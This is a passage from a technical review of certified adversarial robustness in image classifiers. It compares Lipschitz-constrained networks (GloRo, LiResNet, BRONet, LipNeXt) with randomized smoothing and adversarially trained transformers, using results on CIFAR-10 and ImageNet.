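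Some methods constrain the kernel so that the convolution is bounded. AOL extends directly to convolutions, with a sum over overlapping positions. Singla and Feizi's *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021) uses the exponential series, in which powers of A become repeated convolutions with a skew-symmetric kernel. The original version recomputes the series for every input, even after training. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) can compute the combined kernel once and store it, but the saving is limited in practice because that kernel is larger and convolution software is optimised for small kernels.

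Trockman and Kolter work in the frequency domain instead. A Fourier transform rewrites each channel as a sum of waves, and a convolution whose kernel wraps around the image's edges then acts on each frequency separately:

1. Transform the image and the kernel. With c channels, the kernel becomes one c × c matrix of complex numbers per frequency.
2. Apply the Cayley transform to each of these matrices.
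3. Multiply each matrix by the image's c values at that frequency.
4. Transform the result back.

The Fourier transform preserves length, so the convolution is orthogonal if and only if all the small matrices are. In the example above, this replaces one 65,536 × 65,536 matrix with 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64. The computation needed to invert them still grows with the cube of the number of channels. The layer also can't shrink the image by skipping positions, because that step has no inverse. Trockman and Kolter instead move neighbouring pixels into extra channels.

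Existing methods can optimise along the set of orthogonal matrices, but none can yet do the same for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem with a design that has no convolutions, described in the next section.

### Why ReLU wastes part of the bound

A network's true constant can be far below its certified bound of 1. The certificate still divides the margin by 1, so when scores change more slowly than the bound allows, the margins and certified radii are smaller. ReLU causes this loss because its slope is zero for negative inputs. Anil and colleagues proved that a network with weights of spectral norm at most 1 that applies ReLU, or any other increasing function, to each value separately can have slope 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear.

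The absolute value function |x| shows how much slope ReLU can lose. A first layer can map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. ReLU then sets the negative member to zero, and the largest multiple of |x| that the final layer can produce is |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. MinMax, also called MaxMin, instead sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 recovers |x| exactly. Sorting only reorders values, so it preserves length and slope. GroupSort generalizes MinMax to larger groups.

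In the experiments in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020), ReLU networks with orthonormal weights had Lipschitz constants well below 1 and made worse predictions than networks with sorting activations. Anil and colleagues observed that under a tight Lipschitz constraint, training keeps most ReLU inputs positive, where ReLU leaves them unchanged, so the network loses much of its ability to represent nonlinear functions.

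However, only plain stacks of layers have this defect. A layer with a skip connection can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual networks of this kind, with ReLU, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set of inputs. SLL layers have this residual form.

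### Why attention has no finite constant

The large classifiers used with diffusion denoising, such as BEiT-L, are transformers. A transformer divides the image into patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and mixes the tokens by attention. Each output of attention is a weighted average of tokens, with weights that grow exponentially with the products between tokens. Because the input determines both the tokens and their weights, no single constant bounds how much the output can change relative to a change in the input.

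If three tokens are the single numbers 0, c and −c, and all learned weights are 1, the first token gives the others equal weight and its output is 0. Moving that token from 0 to a small number q changes its output by about q(2c² + 1)/3, which is 67q for c = 10 and 6,667q for c = 100. This factor grows without limit as c increases, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

Researchers have built bounded substitutes for dot-product attention, for example by computing the attention weights from distances between tokens. Delattre and Cao note that the resulting bounds grow with the number of tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Lipschitz networks have thus far not been able to use transformers, the architecture behind most recent gains in clean accuracy, whereas smoothing can turn any new transformer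 into a certified classifier.

### Training for margin

A bound on L makes certificates possible, but it does not make them large. The loss has to reward margin explicitly. One option is the hinge loss,

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M),

where M is the correct class's lead over its best rival. The loss falls to zero once the image is correctly labeled and certified at radius ε. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead add √2 · L · ε to every wrong class's score before computing cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, so that the correct class must win with a handicap.

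Later versions also divide the scores by a temperature t, which matters because the margins are small. With two classes and t = 1, a margin of 0.2 converts to a probability of 55%, so training keeps increasing the margin on images that are already certified. With t = 0.05, the same margin converts to 98%, and training focuses on other images. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

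This trade-off arises because the certified radii of two images with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between them. Suppose an unusual photograph of a husky lies close to several photographs of wolves. Moving the boundary past the husky misclassifies it but may bring several wolves up to the required margin. The larger the ε in the loss, the more often such a move lowers the loss. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that for an extremely large ε the best solution is a constant function. A later section covers whether this constraint limits accuracy on real photographs in principle.

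Newer losses enforce the margin more selectively. EMMA (2023) adapts the required margin to the class that is currently the closest rival, and the logit-annealing loss published with BRO in 2025 puts less weight on images that already exceed the target.

### GloRo networks: a class for inputs without a certificate

Leino and colleagues turned certification itself into a classification problem. Their globally robust (GloRo) networks add one more class, written ⊥, with the score

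F_⊥ = second-highest score + √2 · L · ε.

The score of ⊥ is the level a rival could reach relative to the winner in the worst case. The image is certified at ε if the winner scores higher than ⊥, and the network abstains if ⊥ wins. In the earlier example, with 0.9 for "husky", 0.6 for "wolf" and ε = 36/255, ⊥ scores 0.8, so the image is certified. If "husky" scored 0.7, the network would abstain.

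Training uses an ordinary loss on the enlarged set of classes. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, the loss penalizes both wrong answers and right answers without enough margin. The layers need not be orthogonal. The method recomputes L, the product of the spectral norms, throughout training. A large L raises the score of ⊥, so minimizing the loss pushes L down. In their best runs, Leino and colleagues used a loss with separate terms for accuracy and robustness and a weight to balance them.

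The table gives their results at L2 36/255, with attacked accuracy measured by PGD.

| Dataset | Training | Activation | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | ReLU | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | ReLU | 67.9% | 61.3% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | MinMax | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ordinary | ReLU | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | GloRo | ReLU | 27.4% | 25.6% | 15.6% |
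| Tiny ImageNet | GloRo | MinMax | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

Replacing ReLU with MinMax raised certified accuracy by about 7 points and clean accuracy by 8 to 9 points on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The robust network's clean accuracy was still almost 9 points below an ordinary network's on CIFAR-10, while the gap was close to zero on Tiny ImageNet, where the ordinary network's own accuracy was low.

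GloRo training reduced the product bound on CIFAR-10 from 12 million to 15.8. A search found a steepest change of 11.0, and Leino and colleagues estimate that certifying with this value would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. In the same paper's overview of published results, Trockman and Kolter's Cayley network has 59.1% certified and 75.3% clean accuracy, about the same as GloRo, although its orthogonal layers should recover some of the accuracy lost to the loose bound. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a large gain from exact orthogonality alone on small images.

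Abstaining whenever two classes have close scores is a handicap on datasets with many similar categories. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) extends GloRo to certify that the k highest-scoring classes stay the same, so a photograph that could show either of two similar dog breeds can still receive a useful guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on the program that computes L. The power method, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, and its estimate approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore makes L too small and the radius too large. Underestimating the norm by 1% in each of 50 layers would inflate the radius by 65%. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the original GloRo code. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at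 radius 1.58, but more images had adversarial examples within that radius than the program had left uncertified. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping early makes the radius too small.

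## Lipschitz networks on ImageNet from 2023 to 2026

Researchers first certified a Lipschitz network on full-size ImageNet in 2023, and three later models have each raised the record. The table gives their results at an L2 radius of 36/255. Generated images are extra training pictures made by a diffusion model.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
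|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | 86 million | none | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| 2024 | LiResNet++ | under 100 million | 2 million | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Without generated images, the best certified accuracy rose from 35.0% to 37.6% and then to 41.2%, so the latest gain is the largest. When results that use generated images are included, the best figures for each model are 35.0%, 38.3%, 40.7% and 41.2%, and the gains appear to shrink. The two middle figures in this second sequence depend on generated images.

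### LiResNet: a residual block with a tight bound

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, started from GloRo training and asked why it failed on deep networks. Deep networks usually rely on residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a small network of two or three layers. The easily computed bound on a block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g, which is exact only if the input that g stretches most keeps its direction. If g(x) = −x/2, for example, the block halves every vector, but the bound is 1.5. Over twelve such blocks, the bound grows to 130 while the true constant falls to 1/4096.

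In LiResNet, the residual branch g is a single convolution with no activation. The sum x + Conv(x) is therefore also a convolution, which makes it possible to estimate its spectral norm directly. This block is no more expressive than a plain convolution, but it is easier to train. A MinMax activation after each block makes the network nonlinear. With twelve blocks on CIFAR-10, LiResNet reached 66.3% certified accuracy, compared with 60.0% for conventional residual blocks and 59.2% for plain convolutions. With eighteen blocks, LiResNet improved slightly and the plain network no longer converged.

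The second change is a new loss, EMMA. GloRo's extra class penalises only the closest rival of the correct class. On Tiny ImageNet, the closest rival changed between passes for more than 30% of images during the first 100 passes through the data, so training kept lowering one rival's score while another's rose. EMMA adds an amount to every rival's score. This amount corresponds to the radius already certified against that rival, limited to between zero and the target radius, so training requires no margin on an image until the model classifies it correctly. Replacing the older loss with EMMA raised certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 28.8% to about 30%, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

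### LiResNet++: dense layers and generated images

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), Hu, Leino and colleagues added eight orthogonal dense layers to the end of LiResNet. Later papers call the resulting network LiResNet++. Every output of a dense layer depends on every input, and in ordinary networks large dense layers tend to memorise the training set. A tight Lipschitz bound largely prevents this. On CIFAR-10, the new layers and related changes raised certified accuracy from 70.0% to 75.6%, and better use of generated images raised it to 78.1%.

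The dense layers seem to have contributed much less on ImageNet. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, retrained the network without generated images and certified 35.3%, hardly more than the original LiResNet. With 2 million generated images, they certified 38.4%. The generated images therefore probably account for nearly all of the 3.3-point improvement in the published results.

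Images generated by a diffusion model help even when the model learned from the same training set, and the reason is not obvious. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues certified 69.2% after training on real images only, 75.4% with generated images only, and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. They argue that generated images are easier to classify on average. A Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity on unusual photographs and on ones close to a decision boundary. Adding easy images makes these a smaller share of the training set, so the network can use more capacity to widen its margins elsewhere. But the generated images also far outnumber the real ones, and the experiment does not separate the effect of their number from the effect of their being easier.

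### BRONet: spending less effort on easy images

BRONet keeps the overall architecture of LiResNet++ but changes the loss, the step that shrinks the feature map, and most of the convolutions. Lai and colleagues added these changes one at a time on ImageNet, without generated images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet++, retrained | 47.3% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
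| with logit-annealing loss | 47.8% | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| and norm-preserving pooling | 48.8% | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| and BRO convolutions | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |

The loss contributed more than half of the gain at 36/255, although the orthogonal BRO layer gave the network its name. For each image the loss is

−T (1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after a handicap on its score, T is a temperature and β is 5. Without the factor (1 − p)^β this would be ordinary cross-entropy. The factor is about 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so an image with a comfortable margin has almost no further influence on the weights. An earlier loss had rewarded larger margins without limit, so easy images dominated the training.

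### LipNeXt: a network without convolutions

Convolutions are the main obstacle to building larger networks of this kind. BRONet computes them with complex numbers in the frequency domain, and LiResNet repeatedly estimates their spectral norms during training. LipNeXt, published in January 2026, needs neither. Its blocks compute

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here X is the feature map, a grid of positions with a list of channel values at each. R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at one position, S moves some channels to neighbouring positions, and σ is the activation. The network also learns the constants b and the position marker p.

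**Updates that stay orthogonal.** LipNeXt multiplies each orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A, as described in the previous section. The number of terms it uses depends on the size of A, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Below 0.05 the series stops after A², below 0.25 after A³ and below 1 after A⁴. Larger updates use the full exponential. The shortest version is already very accurate, because for skew-symmetric A

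(I + A + A²/2)ᵀ (I + A + A²/2) = I + A⁴/4.

One such update of size 0.05 changes the length of any vector by less than one part in a million. Resetting the matrix to an exactly orthogonal one after each pass through the data removes the accumulated errors.

Many training programs also average the current weights with earlier ones at regular intervals, but the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead apply half the sum of the updates made since the earlier weights to those earlier weights. Omitting either the reset or this averaging lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

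LipNeXt combines information from different parts of the picture by shifting channels instead of using convolutions. It moves one sixteenth of the channels one position left, another sixteenth right, another up and another down, and leaves the remaining three quarters in place. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The shifts don't change the length of the feature vector and need no parameters. Without them, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%, perhaps because this removed information about where features had been.

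A theorem motivates this choice. Hu and colleagues state that a convolution applied to each channel separately, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution with such a kernel only shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign.

To preserve distances, a kernel must be at right angles to every shifted copy of itself. A kernel with two or more non-zero entries fails this requirement. If a copy is shifted so that its first non-zero entry, in reading order, lands on the last one of the original, no other non-zero entries overlap. The inner product is then the product of these two entries, which is not zero.

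The argument works only if the image is large enough that the shifted copy does not wrap around the edge and meet the original again. The published theorem omits this condition, and its proof assumes an equality that does not always hold. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances, although it is not a shift. The conclusion does hold for 3 × 3 kernels on the 16 × 16 feature maps of LiResNet, whose general layout LipNeXt adopts. The theorem covers only convolutions that keep channels separate. BRONet's convolutions mix channels, and many channel-mixing convolutions are orthogonal without being shifts.

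LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, replaces a fraction β of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it does not loosen the Lipschitz bound. With β = 0.5 and suitable rotations before and after, it equals MinMax. LipNeXt uses β = 0.75, which gave half a percentage point higher certified accuracy than MinMax on CIFAR-10.

At the end, L2 pooling reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. This preserves the length of the whole feature map and cannot increase the distance between two maps. Plain averaging over 256 positions would shrink that length by a factor of at least 16.

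The simpler operations also allow 16-bit arithmetic, but LiResNet's training sometimes produced numbers too large to store in that format. On eight H100 GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes with the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes with BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

Hu and colleagues also trained separate copies for radius 1, the usual benchmark for smoothing. The 2-billion-parameter network certified 22.4% of images with 41.0% clean accuracy, and the smaller one certified 21.1% with 40.2%. LiResNet certified 14.2% with 18.8% clean accuracy. Training LipNeXt for the larger radius lowered its clean accuracy by 16 points, from 57.0% to 41.0%. The comparison at radius 1 does not include LiResNet++ or BRONet, so the 8-point gain in certified accuracy is over LiResNet, a much smaller network from 2023.

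### What the scaling study suggests

To save computation, Hu and colleagues used 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes to study the effect of network size at radius 1. They first fixed the depth at 32 blocks and varied the width (the number of channels). Each step in the table roughly doubles the number of parameters.

| Width | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
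| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. The gains from depth did level off. At width 2,048, going from 8 to 16, 32 and 64 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 24.7%, 26.2% and 26.9%, but 128 blocks gave 26.8%. With the total fixed at 1 billion parameters, 32 blocks did best.

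This is the strongest evidence for Hu and colleagues' view that Lipschitz networks can benefit from scale as other networks have. Earlier designs had stopped improving at far smaller sizes. The gains are modest, however. On all 1,000 classes, the one doubling they tested, from 1 to 2 billion parameters, added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at 36/255. At 1.3 points per doubling, reaching the 37% that smoothing certified in 2019 would take about eleven more doublings, to more than 4 trillion parameters. At the faster rate of the 400-class study, it would take about eight, to some 500 billion. Extrapolating a trend this far is unreliable, but it shows that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to close the gap.

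The supply of training images may become a limit sooner. On the small datasets, Hu and colleagues found that enlarging LipNeXt further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, and that adding generated images reduced this overfitting. On ImageNet, going from 64 to 128 blocks similarly raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered certified accuracy. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, whereas BRONet gained 3.1 points from them at 36/255, so adding them is an obvious next experiment. The LipNeXt paper also proposes training on large collections of captioned images.

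### Why these networks underfit

A network underfits if it cannot learn even its training set well. Hu and colleagues note that LiResNet still lacks the capacity to overfit the small CIFAR-10 training set at the size where adding blocks and channels stops helping. An ordinary network can fit an awkward photograph by making its scores change steeply around it. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so if it fits that photograph, the neighbouring ones may lose their margin, as with the husky among wolves in the previous section. Classifying all of them correctly with a margin takes a more complicated function.

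Loose bounds on the layers make this worse, because training then restricts the network more than the certificate requires. The looseness compounds with depth, and Hu and colleagues suspect this is why stacking more LiResNet blocks stopped helping. LipNeXt's orthogonal matrices avoid most of the looseness, but adding depth eventually stops helping LipNeXt too, so looseness is probably not the whole explanation.

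There are also theoretical arguments for larger networks. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting data smoothly can require d times as many parameters as fitting it without requiring smoothness, where d is the number of input values. For ImageNet pictures, d is 150,528. Taken literally, this means a task that needs 10 million parameters without smoothness would need 1.5 trillion with it. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Leino showing that a tight Lipschitz certificate requires further capacity, because the scores must change evenly throughout the neighbourhood of the boundary.

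Lai and colleagues offer a different, less convincing theoretical argument. They rearrange a standard result on generalisation to show that if a family of networks has low complexity, its training loss cannot fall far below its test error. This does not imply that either must be high. Their upper limit on complexity is also far too loose. It equals the average length of an image times L/τ, where τ is the target margin. An image with typical pixel values of 0.5 has a length of about 194, so with L = 1 and a margin of 2 the limit is 97, although the complexity can never exceed 1.

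ImageNet's many classes add to the difficulty. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet at radius 1 on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes. As the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000, an ordinary network lost about 10 points of clean accuracy, while LiResNet's clean and certified accuracy each fell by about 30 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that boundaries between so many classes are hard to keep away from real images. ImageNet also contains wrong labels and photographs with several objects, for which a wide margin around a single label makes little sense.

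### Lipschitz networks compared with smoothing

The table sets the best Lipschitz result at radius 1 beside two smoothing results from earlier sections.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1 | Runs per certificate | Classifier pretrained on extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 | no |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2019 | 57% | 37% | 100,000 | no |
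| DDS, 2022 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 10,000 | yes |

Smoothing also certifies more images at 36/255, the radius that papers on Lipschitz networks prefer. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of test images at that radius, while smoothing certified 49% in 2019 and 71.1% with DDS even at the larger radius of 0.5.

Part of DDS's lead comes from its pretrained classifier, while LipNeXt was trained only on the standard ImageNet training set. But pretraining cannot explain why LipNeXt trails the smoothed ResNet-50, which used no extra data either. The gap also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1, Hu and colleagues reached 35.1% certified accuracy with LiResNet++, about the same as DDS's 35.5% and well above the 22% that smoothing achieved in 2019.

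The clearest advantage of Lipschitz networks is speed. Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with LiResNet in less than a minute, while DDS takes about eight minutes for one image on one A100. Even if LiResNet used all eight A100s of the machine it was trained on, it needed roughly 50,000 times less computation per image. A camera system that needs a certificate for every frame could use a Lipschitz network, but not DDS. Fast certification also makes it practical to test on all 50,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 to 2 points for the subsets usually used to test smoothing.

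The deterministic guarantee is a smaller advantage than papers on Lipschitz networks suggest. The number of noisy copies smoothing needs grows only logarithmically as the permitted error rate falls, not exponentially as Hu and colleagues write. When the vote is unanimous, certifying the same radius at an error rate a thousand times lower than usual takes only twice as many copies.

Faulty code can also void a deterministic proof, and unlike an unlucky sample, such an error recurs on every run. The original GloRo program was one case. Hu and colleagues found another while preparing their comparison, when they had to correct the public code for SLL layers because it did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers. Lai and colleagues found that another method, LOT, could fail to produce orthogonal layers from a common choice of starting weights, even after 50 rounds of its internal calculation.

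## Has the gap between certified and attacked accuracy narrowed?

The gap between certified and attacked accuracy can be measured within one model or between two. The within-model gap is the difference between a classifier's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. It consists of the images that are classified correctly under every attack tried but not proven robust, so it shows how much robustness the proof may be missing. The between-model gap compares the best certified classifier, which on ImageNet uses smoothing or a Lipschitz network, with the best adversarially trained one. It shows how much accuracy a user gives up to have a proof. Both comparisons require the same norm and radius on each side.

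The gap between certified and attacked accuracy can be tiny within one model but large between models. Lai and colleagues list three CIFAR-10 networks designed for certification under the L∞ norm. At L∞ 8/255, these networks certify 34.6% to 35.3% of test images and correctly classify 34.8% to 35.7% under attack, so the within-model gap is at most 0.4 points. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network correctly classifies 74% under attack at the same radius, which makes the between-model gap almost 39 points.

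### How AutoAttack works

Most attacked accuracies in this comparison come from AutoAttack, whose four attacks work as follows:

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to increase the ordinary classification loss.
- The second uses the same search but aims at particular wrong classes. Its loss stays the same when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant, so extreme confidence does not make the gradient vanish.
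- FAB looks for the nearest image with a different label.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's scores, so it still works when gradients are useless.

For ImageNet, *RobustBench* runs AutoAttack on a fixed set of 5,000 validation images.

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), the accuracy of an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer under attack depended more on the choice of attack than on the number of PGD steps. Its ImageNet accuracy at L∞ 4/255 was 41.4% under 20 steps of PGD, 40.9% under 100 steps and 38.6% under AutoAttack.

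### Attacks on Lipschitz networks

Several groups have attacked their own Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified and attacked accuracy at three L2 radii, with the percentage-point difference in brackets. The 2021 results use PGD, and the later ones use AutoAttack.

| Year | Network | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GloRo | 58.4% / 69.2% (10.8) | | |
| 2022 | CPL | 64.4% / 71.3% (6.9) | | |
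| 2023 | SLL | (up to 4.5) | (up to 9.6) | (up to 14.1) |
| 2024 | LiResNet++ | 78.1% / 82.3% (4.2) | 66.6% / 76.4% (9.8) | 53.5% / 69.6% (16.1) |
| 2025 | BRONet-M | 69.9% / 76.1% (6.2) | 55.3% / 69.7% (14.4) | 40.4% / 62.6% (22.2) |

CPL is a residual design related to SLL, and BRONet-M is a smaller version of BRONet. The SLL figures are the largest differences that *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) reports for its networks. The SLL figures deserve less weight than the others because the public SLL code did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers.

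At 36/255, the gap between a model's certified and attacked accuracy fell from 10.8 points for GloRo in 2021 to 4.2 for LiResNet++ in 2024. The true improvement may be smaller, because AutoAttack would probably have lowered GloRo's attacked accuracy and so narrowed the 2021 gap. Or it may be larger, because LiResNet++ has to maintain its margins on far more images. GloRo certified 84% of the images it still classified correctly under attack, and LiResNet++ certified 95%.

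BRONet-M is newer than LiResNet++ but has a wider gap. Lai and colleagues trained BRONet-M without generated images, while Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet++ with three generated images for every real one. The networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

The pattern is the same on Tiny ImageNet at 36/255, where the gap was 9.9 points for GloRo, 5.9 for LiResNet++ and 7.1 for BRONet-M. At 108/255, BRONet-M certified 12.3% of images but classified 27.5% correctly under attack, so more than half of those correctly classified images had no certificate.

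In every row with more than one radius, the gap widens as the radius grows. SLL's largest gap is 21.7 points, at radius 1. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the same trend in networks that label every pixel of a picture. The networks, which separated pets from their background, were tested against three segmentation attacks designed to lower the share of correctly labeled pixels, and only the most successful attack on each image was counted. One suggested explanation for the widening gap is that the attacks may be too weak at large radii, in which case the networks are less robust than they appear.

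Lai and colleagues also use their attack results to check the certificates, since a valid certified accuracy can never exceed the attacked accuracy of the same network. BRONet-M passes this check on all three datasets they tested. But comparing only totals is a weak check. If a faulty program certified 70% of images and an attack broke 24%, the program could pass even though some of the broken images were among those certified. A stricter test would attack each certified image and look for a single success.

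### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

A smoothed classifier is harder to attack because it returns a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. A tiny change to the image usually changes no individual vote, so the vote count gives no useful gradient. The attack in SmoothAdv instead averages the probability of the correct class over the noisy copies, computes the gradient of this average with respect to the image, and takes a PGD step in the direction that lowers it. Using more noisy copies makes the direction more accurate but takes more computation.

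Predicting a label from 100 copies with DDS takes about six seconds, so an attack of 100 steps with 100 copies each would take about ten minutes per image, not counting the time to compute gradients. The result of a weak attack on such a classifier may therefore reflect the attacker's computing budget more than the classifier's robustness.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) examines how much of smoothing's gap comes from the proof. The usual theorem allows for a worst-case base classifier whose output changes abruptly, which is impossible for a network with a known Lipschitz constant. The paper smooths a LiResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and calculates certified radii with and without using the network's Lipschitz constant. Using it brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under an L2 PGD attack, so part of the original gap arose because the standard proof does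 not use this constant.

However, the new certified accuracy is an approximation rather than a guarantee. The comparison is also weaker because the attack targeted the underlying network, so its result is not necessarily an upper limit on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy. The paper acknowledges that the attack should ideally target the smoothed classifier directly, as Salman and colleagues did in 2019.

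### What the within-model gap could be on ImageNet

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues include ImageNet in their AutoAttack results for LiResNet++ and BRONet-M. But attacked accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the gap is at most the difference between clean and certified accuracy. The table gives this limit, calculated from the results in earlier sections.

| Year | Classifier | L2 radius | Clean | Certified | Largest possible gap |
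|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Smoothed ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 18 points |
| 2022 | DDS | 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 11.7 points |
| 2019 | Smoothed ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 20 points |
| 2022 | DDS | 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 22.8 points |
| 2023 | LiResNet | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 10.6 points |
| 2025 | BRONet, no generated images | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% | 11.7 points |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8 points |

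For smoothing at radius 0.5, the upper limit on the gap between certified and attacked accuracy fell by about 6 points from 2019 to 2022. At that radius, DDS certifies 86% of the images it labels correctly, compared with 73% for the ResNet-50. At radius 1.0, the limit rose slightly.

For Lipschitz networks, the limit on the gap rose by about 5 points between 2023 and 2026, because clean accuracy improved by 11.4 points and certified accuracy by only 6.2. The within-model gap itself may or may not have widened. If attacks would succeed on the images that LipNeXt classifies correctly but cannot certify, the gap is small. The narrowing on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be assumed for ImageNet.

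### Adversarial training at the scale of a billion images

Attacked accuracy on ImageNet has risen quickly since 2022. In September of that year, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported 47.6% at L∞ 4/255 for the transformer XCiT-L12. A month later, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* presented its 38.6% as a new record, although the XCiT result was 9 points higher. By 2023 the best result was 59.6%, for a Swin-L transformer.

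Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised it to 71.0%. Their method, AdvXL, makes adversarial training affordable for networks of up to a billion parameters. Adversarial training is expensive because each training step first has to compute an attack, which takes several extra passes through the network. AdvXL therefore divides the work into two stages:

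1. Train for a long time on small images, 112 × 112 pixels or less, with an attack of only one or two steps.
2. Train briefly on 224 × 224 images with a three-step attack. The two largest networks then continue for a short time at 336 × 336.

In a test with a smaller transformer, long training on 112 × 112 images gave 39.3% accuracy under PGD. The short second stage raised this to 52.5%. Using full-size images in both stages gave 54.5%, but the first stage then took four times as much computation.

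The largest training set, DataComp-1B, contains about 1.3 billion web pictures with captions instead of category labels. AdvXL uses a CLIP text encoder with fixed weights to turn each caption into a list of numbers. It trains the image network to produce a matching list for each picture, even after an attack has altered it.

The next table shows how accuracy rose with larger networks and more training data. PGD accuracy is measured at L∞ 4/255, and ImageNet-21K is the larger collection from which the standard 1,000 categories come.

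| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | with ImageNet-21K | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | with ImageNet-21K | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H | with DataComp-1B | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Going from ViT-L to ViT-H raised attacked accuracy by 0.2 points when the networks trained only on ImageNet, and by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. Larger networks evidently need more images to benefit from their size. The networks given more data also trained for longer, but when Wang and colleagues kept the training length fixed, ImageNet-21K still raised ViT-L's attacked accuracy by 1.4 points.

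The final ViT-g model has about a billion parameters and labels 83.9% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.0% for L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 and 70.4% for L2 perturbations of up to 2. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as training Swin-L, the previous best model.

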